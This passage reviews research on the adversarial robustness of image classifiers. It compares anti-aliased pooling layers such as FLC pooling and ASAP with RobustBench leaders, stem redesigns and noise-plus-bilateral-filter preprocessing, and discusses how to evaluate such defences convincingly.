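In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues wrote that FLC pooling prevents catastrophic overfitting. In the summary of her dissertation's chapter on alias-free downsampling, Grabinski writes only that FLC pooling and ASAP reduced the risk of it. The weaker claim fits the Wide-ResNet run that lost most of its robustness. In the chapter, she treats ASAP as an extension of FLC pooling that differs only in the Hamming window, and she uses the stabilised transform in both layers. She also extends the tests to PGD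 adversarial training and to shifted images.

Grabinski and colleagues revised the ASAP paper in September 2025, adding Steffen Jung as an author. In the new abstract, they present FLC pooling and ASAP together and say that both produce more stable features. In the 2023 abstract, they had written that FLC pooling lacked native robustness to common corruptions. This contradicted their own ImageNet results, in which FLC pooling improved that robustness almost as much as ASAP did.

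The revision also weakens the abstract's claim about aliasing. In 2023, Grabinski and colleagues wrote that earlier work had shown a direct link between networks' lack of robustness and sampling errors, with the two "directly attributed" to one another. In 2025, they write only of a strong correlation between aliasing and vulnerability.

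## 2023 to 2026: how anti-aliased networks stand against the strongest defences

Most tests of anti-aliased networks compare them with baselines that the same group trained. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, allows a wider comparison. This collection, from which Grabinski and colleagues took their robust networks, lists 75 defended CIFAR-10 networks and gives the best known estimate of each one's robust accuracy at 8/255, usually from AutoAttack. The estimates range from 41.44% to 73.71%.

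### Where the leaders get their robustness

The first row of this table comes from the 2022 experiments with FLC pooling, and the others come from RobustBench. Accuracies are in percent:

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 with FLC pooling | FGSM, Grabinski and colleagues | 84.81 | 36.69 |
| PreActResNet-18 | FGSM, Wong and colleagues | 83.34 | 43.21 |
| PreActResNet-18 | FGSM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 79.84 | 43.93 |
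| PreActResNet-18 | With generated images | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | With generated images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | With generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The network with FLC pooling would rank below all 75. Wong and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture with ordinary strides and also trains with FGSM, is 6.5 points more robust. Part of that gap probably comes from the training recipe, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues got 45.9% under PGD from FLC pooling with their own recipe. Even so, avoiding the collapse only makes a network as robust as others that train on single-step attacks.

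The larger gains come from more data, bigger networks and stronger attacks during training. Adding images from a generative model to the training set raises the small PreActResNet-18 to 58.50%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network for 10,000 epochs on 500 million generated images. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) still uses that network's 73.71% as the result to beat. Its training code builds on Bartoldson and colleagues' code and attacks every training image with ten PGD steps.

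None of the 75 entries has a title or architecture name that mentions anti-aliasing. Most are WideResNets, which downsample with ordinary strides, so a network can rank among the most robust even if its layers permit aliasing. These networks may alias little in practice, since adversarial training was associated with low aliasing in the 2022 measurements. The list contains no alias-free network trained on this much data, so it cannot show whether one would do better.

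On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used multi-step adversarial training to bring an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 to 42.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and a redesigned one to 48.94%. The ResNet-50 with FLC pooling had reached about 27% with single-step training.

### Delaying the downsampling

Among other changes, Peng and colleagues' redesign alters how the network downsamples. The first layers of a network, called its stem, usually shrink the image quickly. ResNet-50 applies a 7-by-7 convolution with stride 2 and then max pooling with stride 2, so its first residual block works at a quarter of the original height and width. Peng and colleagues tried two alternatives. "Postponed downsampling" drops the max pooling and moves its stride into the first residual block. A "patchify" stem, common in vision transformers, cuts the image into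 non-overlapping squares and applies the same filters to each. They also tried a patchify stem with a smaller stride, which makes the squares overlap.

They trained each variant on ImageNet with Wong and colleagues' FGSM method and attacked it with ten-step PGD at 4/255:

| Stem | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| Postponed downsampling | 57.08 | 33.08 |
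| 4-by-4 filter, stride 4 | 55.40 | 31.68 |
| 4-by-4 filter, stride 3 | 55.75 | 32.41 |
| 4-by-4 filter, stride 2 | 56.58 | 32.83 |
| 4-by-4 filter, stride 1 | 56.72 | 33.20 |
| 2-by-2 filter, stride 2 | 56.38 | 31.91 |

Robust accuracy rises each time the stride of the 4-by-4 filter gets smaller, as the aliasing account predicts. The two stems with stride 2 also fit this account, since the one with the longer filter is 0.9 points more robust. Along one axis, its four weights can cancel up to three frequencies before the stride folds them, while the shorter filter's two weights can cancel only one.

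The same numbers have other explanations. A smaller stride leaves a larger map after the stem, so the next layers have more values to work with. The success of postponed downsampling is also surprising from a sampling point of view, because it moves a stride into a residual block, whose skip connection usually cannot blur. None of the stems contains a fixed low-pass filter, and Peng and colleagues credit the smaller strides and the overlap between filter positions.

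Delaying downsampling gains less when other improvements come first. Peng and colleagues rebuilt ResNet-50 in four cumulative steps, training each version three times. Under PGD at 4/255, redistributing depth and width among the stages added 3.28 points, a new stem that delays downsampling added 1.03, squeeze-and-excitation blocks (which rescale each channel) added 1.53, and a smooth activation added 3.22. The new stem also had 96 channels instead of 64, and that change alone had added 1.47 points to the ordinary ResNet-50. The delay in downsampling may therefore account for only a fraction of a point.

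Peng and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the finished design. With multi-step training, the design raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the attack from 34.96% to 44.14%. If each design change contributed the same share of the gain as under PGD, the stem accounted for about one of those nine points. On CIFAR-10, the design raised a WideResNet-70-16 from 70.69% to 71.07%. The stem could not have contributed much there, because WideResNets for such small images do not downsample in their first layers.

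Two experiments with activations give mixed evidence that ReLUs cause harmful aliasing. Replacing every ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised accuracy under PGD by 3.48 points, more than any change to the stem. But cutting the number of ReLUs in each block from three to one lowered the average accuracy from 30.43% to 24.84%. If ReLUs did harm mainly by creating high frequencies, using fewer should have helped. This second test is rough, because removing activations also limits the functions a network can represent.

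### Larger first filters and random noise

Peng and colleagues tested their stems against an attacker. For random noise, there is a theorem about the first layer. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove that the noise energy after a low-pass first layer falls with the square of the filter's width. For a plain average, the proof takes one line. A filter with weights $w_j$ turns independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ into noise of variance $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$. A $k$-by-$k$ average has $k^2$ weights of $1/k^2$ each, which gives

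$$\sigma^2\cdot k^2\cdot\Bigl(\frac{1}{k^2}\Bigr)^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}.$$

The theorem extends this to a bound of $C\sigma^2/k^2$, with $C$ independent of $k$, for any filter whose response to a wave of frequency $r$ stays below $(1+\beta kr)^{-1-\delta}$ for some positive $\beta$ and $\delta$. A second theorem covers downsampling by a factor $s$ after a low-pass filter whose width grows with $s$, where the noise energy per output value falls as $1/s^2$. For $s=2$, this matches FLC pooling, which lets through a quarter of the noise power.

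Kim and colleagues checked the condition on box and Gaussian filters, but a trained first layer may not satisfy it. Trained first layers usually include edge detectors, which respond more strongly to fine detail than to uniform brightness.

Even where the bound holds, it does not protect against an attacker. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can move the output of any average by the full budget, whatever its width. For example, if every pixel in a 7-by-7 average changes by $\pm8/255$ with random signs, the output typically moves by about $1.1/255$, but it moves by the full $8/255$ if an attacker gives all 49 changes the same sign.

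A low-pass filter of width $k$ passes roughly $1/k^2$ of the energy of random noise, but an attacker can put the whole perturbation budget into the frequencies that it passes. A wider filter therefore leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, but it does not weaken the lowest-frequency patterns.

Kim and colleagues also compare average and max pooling. For a window of $m$ values, averaging divides the noise variance by $m$, while taking the maximum pushes the output upwards, because the largest of several noisy values tends to be one that the noise has raised. Their theorem shows that a perturbation with $L_2$ norm $r$ can change the average by at most $r/\sqrt m$ but the maximum by as much as $r$. Average pooling loses this advantage under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, since either output can then change by as much as $\epsilon$.

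When a layer halves a whole map in both directions, a stride with no filter can pass on all of a perturbation's $L_2$ norm, while FLC pooling can pass on at most half. Average pooling over 2-by-2 windows has the same limit as FLC pooling, and the worst perturbation for both is a uniform shift. By this measure, FLC pooling's exact frequency cut makes it no safer than average pooling.

In experiments with noise, the first pooling layer mattered most. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five small data sets and added Gaussian noise to the test images. Replacing max pooling with average pooling in the stem raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft photographs, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on bird photographs. Using average pooling at every downsampling step did better than using it only in the stem on two of the five data sets and worse on three.

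Their evidence from 1,174 pretrained models is harder to interpret, because they score a model by how many places it gains in the accuracy ranking on noisy images. A vision transformer with 32-pixel patches gains 506 places and one with 16-pixel patches gains 375, which Kim and colleagues take as support for larger filters. However, the two models lose almost the same amount of accuracy, 16.5 and 16.9 points respectively, and the one with smaller patches remains more accurate on noisy images, at 62.21% against 58.44%. Kim and colleagues state that their study does not cover adversarial perturbations. Peng and colleagues found that enlarging the squares in their patchify stems from 2-by-2 to 4-by-4 slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

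### Noise plus an edge-preserving filter

Stalder and colleagues filter the image itself. Their preprocessor first adds Gaussian noise to every colour value, with a variance of 0.032. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about $46/255$, nearly six times the usual attack budget. It then applies a bilateral filter many times. Such a filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, in which a neighbour counts for less if it is far away or differs in brightness:

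$$I'(p)=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q I(q)\,G_s(\lVert p-q\rVert)\,G_r(|I(p)-I(q)|).$$

Here $G_s$ and $G_r$ are bell curves and $W_p$ makes the weights sum to one. Because pixels across an edge differ in brightness, the filter smooths texture and keeps edges sharp. It is not an anti-aliasing filter, since sharp edges contain high frequencies that the network's strides can still alias.

The theory of Stalder and colleagues explains why filtering alone may do little. Near an image, a filter acts on small changes like a matrix $J$, so an attacker who wants a change $a$ to remain after filtering must submit $J^{-1}a$. If the filter shrinks every change to at most $\lambda<1$ times its size, the submitted change must be at least $1/\lambda$ times as large as $a$, and may exceed the budget. Stalder and colleagues assume an ideal filter that shrinks every deviation from a natural image. A low-pass filter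 such as the one in FLC pooling passes low-frequency changes at full strength, so for those $\lambda$ equals 1 and the attacker doesn't need a larger change.

The experiments without adversarial training are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, a small network kept 0.2% accuracy under APGD. With the bilateral filter it kept 1.0%, with noise 25.5%, and with both 36.5%. An attack that averages its gradients over random draws of the noise (expectation over transformation) cut the last two figures to 12.0% and 18.9%. Most of the protection comes from the noise, and much of it disappears when the attack accounts for the randomness.

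With adversarial training and generated images, the results come close to the record. "Averaged AutoAttack" is the version that allows for randomness, and a dash means that the network is not random. Accuracies are in percent:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 88.96 | 61.60 | – |
| The same with preprocessor | 88.24 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 93.04 | 71.41 | – |
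| The same with preprocessor | 90.12 | 74.32 | 73.00 |
| WideResNet-94-16, no preprocessor | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |

Stalder and colleagues present the 74.32% as an improvement of 0.6 points on the previous best for networks not modified after training. The fair figure for a random network is 73.00%, which is below the old record, and clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower. The efficiency result is more solid, since their network is roughly half the size of the record holder and trained on a tenth as many generated images. The preprocessor helps larger networks less. Against averaged AutoAttack, it adds 5.6 points to the smaller network and 1.6 to the larger one, although the larger one trained on a third as many generated images as its counterpart.

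They also wrote an attack for their own defence that leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the bilateral filter alone. At budgets above 8/255, the preprocessor's advantage was much smaller under this attack than under the standard ones, and Stalder and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking by the filter. They justify leaving out the noise by saying that the filtered clean image is the average output of the preprocessor. This would be true of a linear filter but is not true of a bilateral one, because its weights depend on the pixel values, which the noise changes. A stronger attack may therefore exist.

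### What a convincing test needs

This section gives priority to AutoAttack results because PGD alone can rank defences wrongly. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Peng and colleagues, accuracy was three to seven points higher under 20-step PGD than under AutoAttack, depending on the training method. Under PGD, their redesigned ResNet-50 scored 55.19% after standard adversarial training and 56.47% after a variant called MART. Under AutoAttack, it scored 50.94% after standard adversarial training and 49.19% after MART. Many of the gains reported for anti-aliasing are no larger than these differences.

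AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, so Croce and colleagues invite attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's results show signs of an overestimate. To keep the standard test meaningful, RobustBench accepts only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. BlurPool, FLC pooling and ASAP meet all three conditions, but the noise used by Stalder and colleagues violates the second.

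An attack adapted to FLC pooling or ASAP could still do better than a general one. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, PGD and APGD take sign steps as FGSM does, and the first alias-free layer removes part of each step. An adapted attack would search only among patterns that survive the first frequency cut. It could also start from perturbations that already fool an ordinary network with the same training.

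Several seeds are necessary because the effects are small when no run collapses. The 2023 runs with ASAP and FLC pooling suggested gains of half a point to three points. In the stepwise redesign by Peng and colleagues, the standard deviation under PGD at 4/255 was 0.10 to 0.31 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.25. Three seeds would then be enough to detect a one-point gain clearly, but a half-point gain only barely.

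Measuring the effect of pooling requires a baseline with ordinary strides that trained well on the same schedule. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 that Peng and colleagues trained with FGSM reached 30.59% accuracy under ten-step PGD, above the 27.29% reported in the 2022 FLC pooling paper, but the FLC network had much higher clean accuracy and may have faced a stronger attack. Comparing the two gives almost no evidence about pooling.

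A suitable baseline for CIFAR-10 already exists. Peng and colleagues and Stalder and colleagues each trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs with multi-step attacks and one million generated images. The two networks scored 61.66% and 61.60% under AutoAttack, although their clean accuracies differed by 1.6 points. This architecture downsamples at only two stages, so swapping in BlurPool or FLC pooling would be a small change. Stalder and colleagues report about seven days of training on four graphics cards for a network of this size, so a university group could train three seeds for each type of downsampling layer. If the alias-free version did no better, aliasing at the strides would explain little of the vulnerability that remains in networks already trained on strong attacks.
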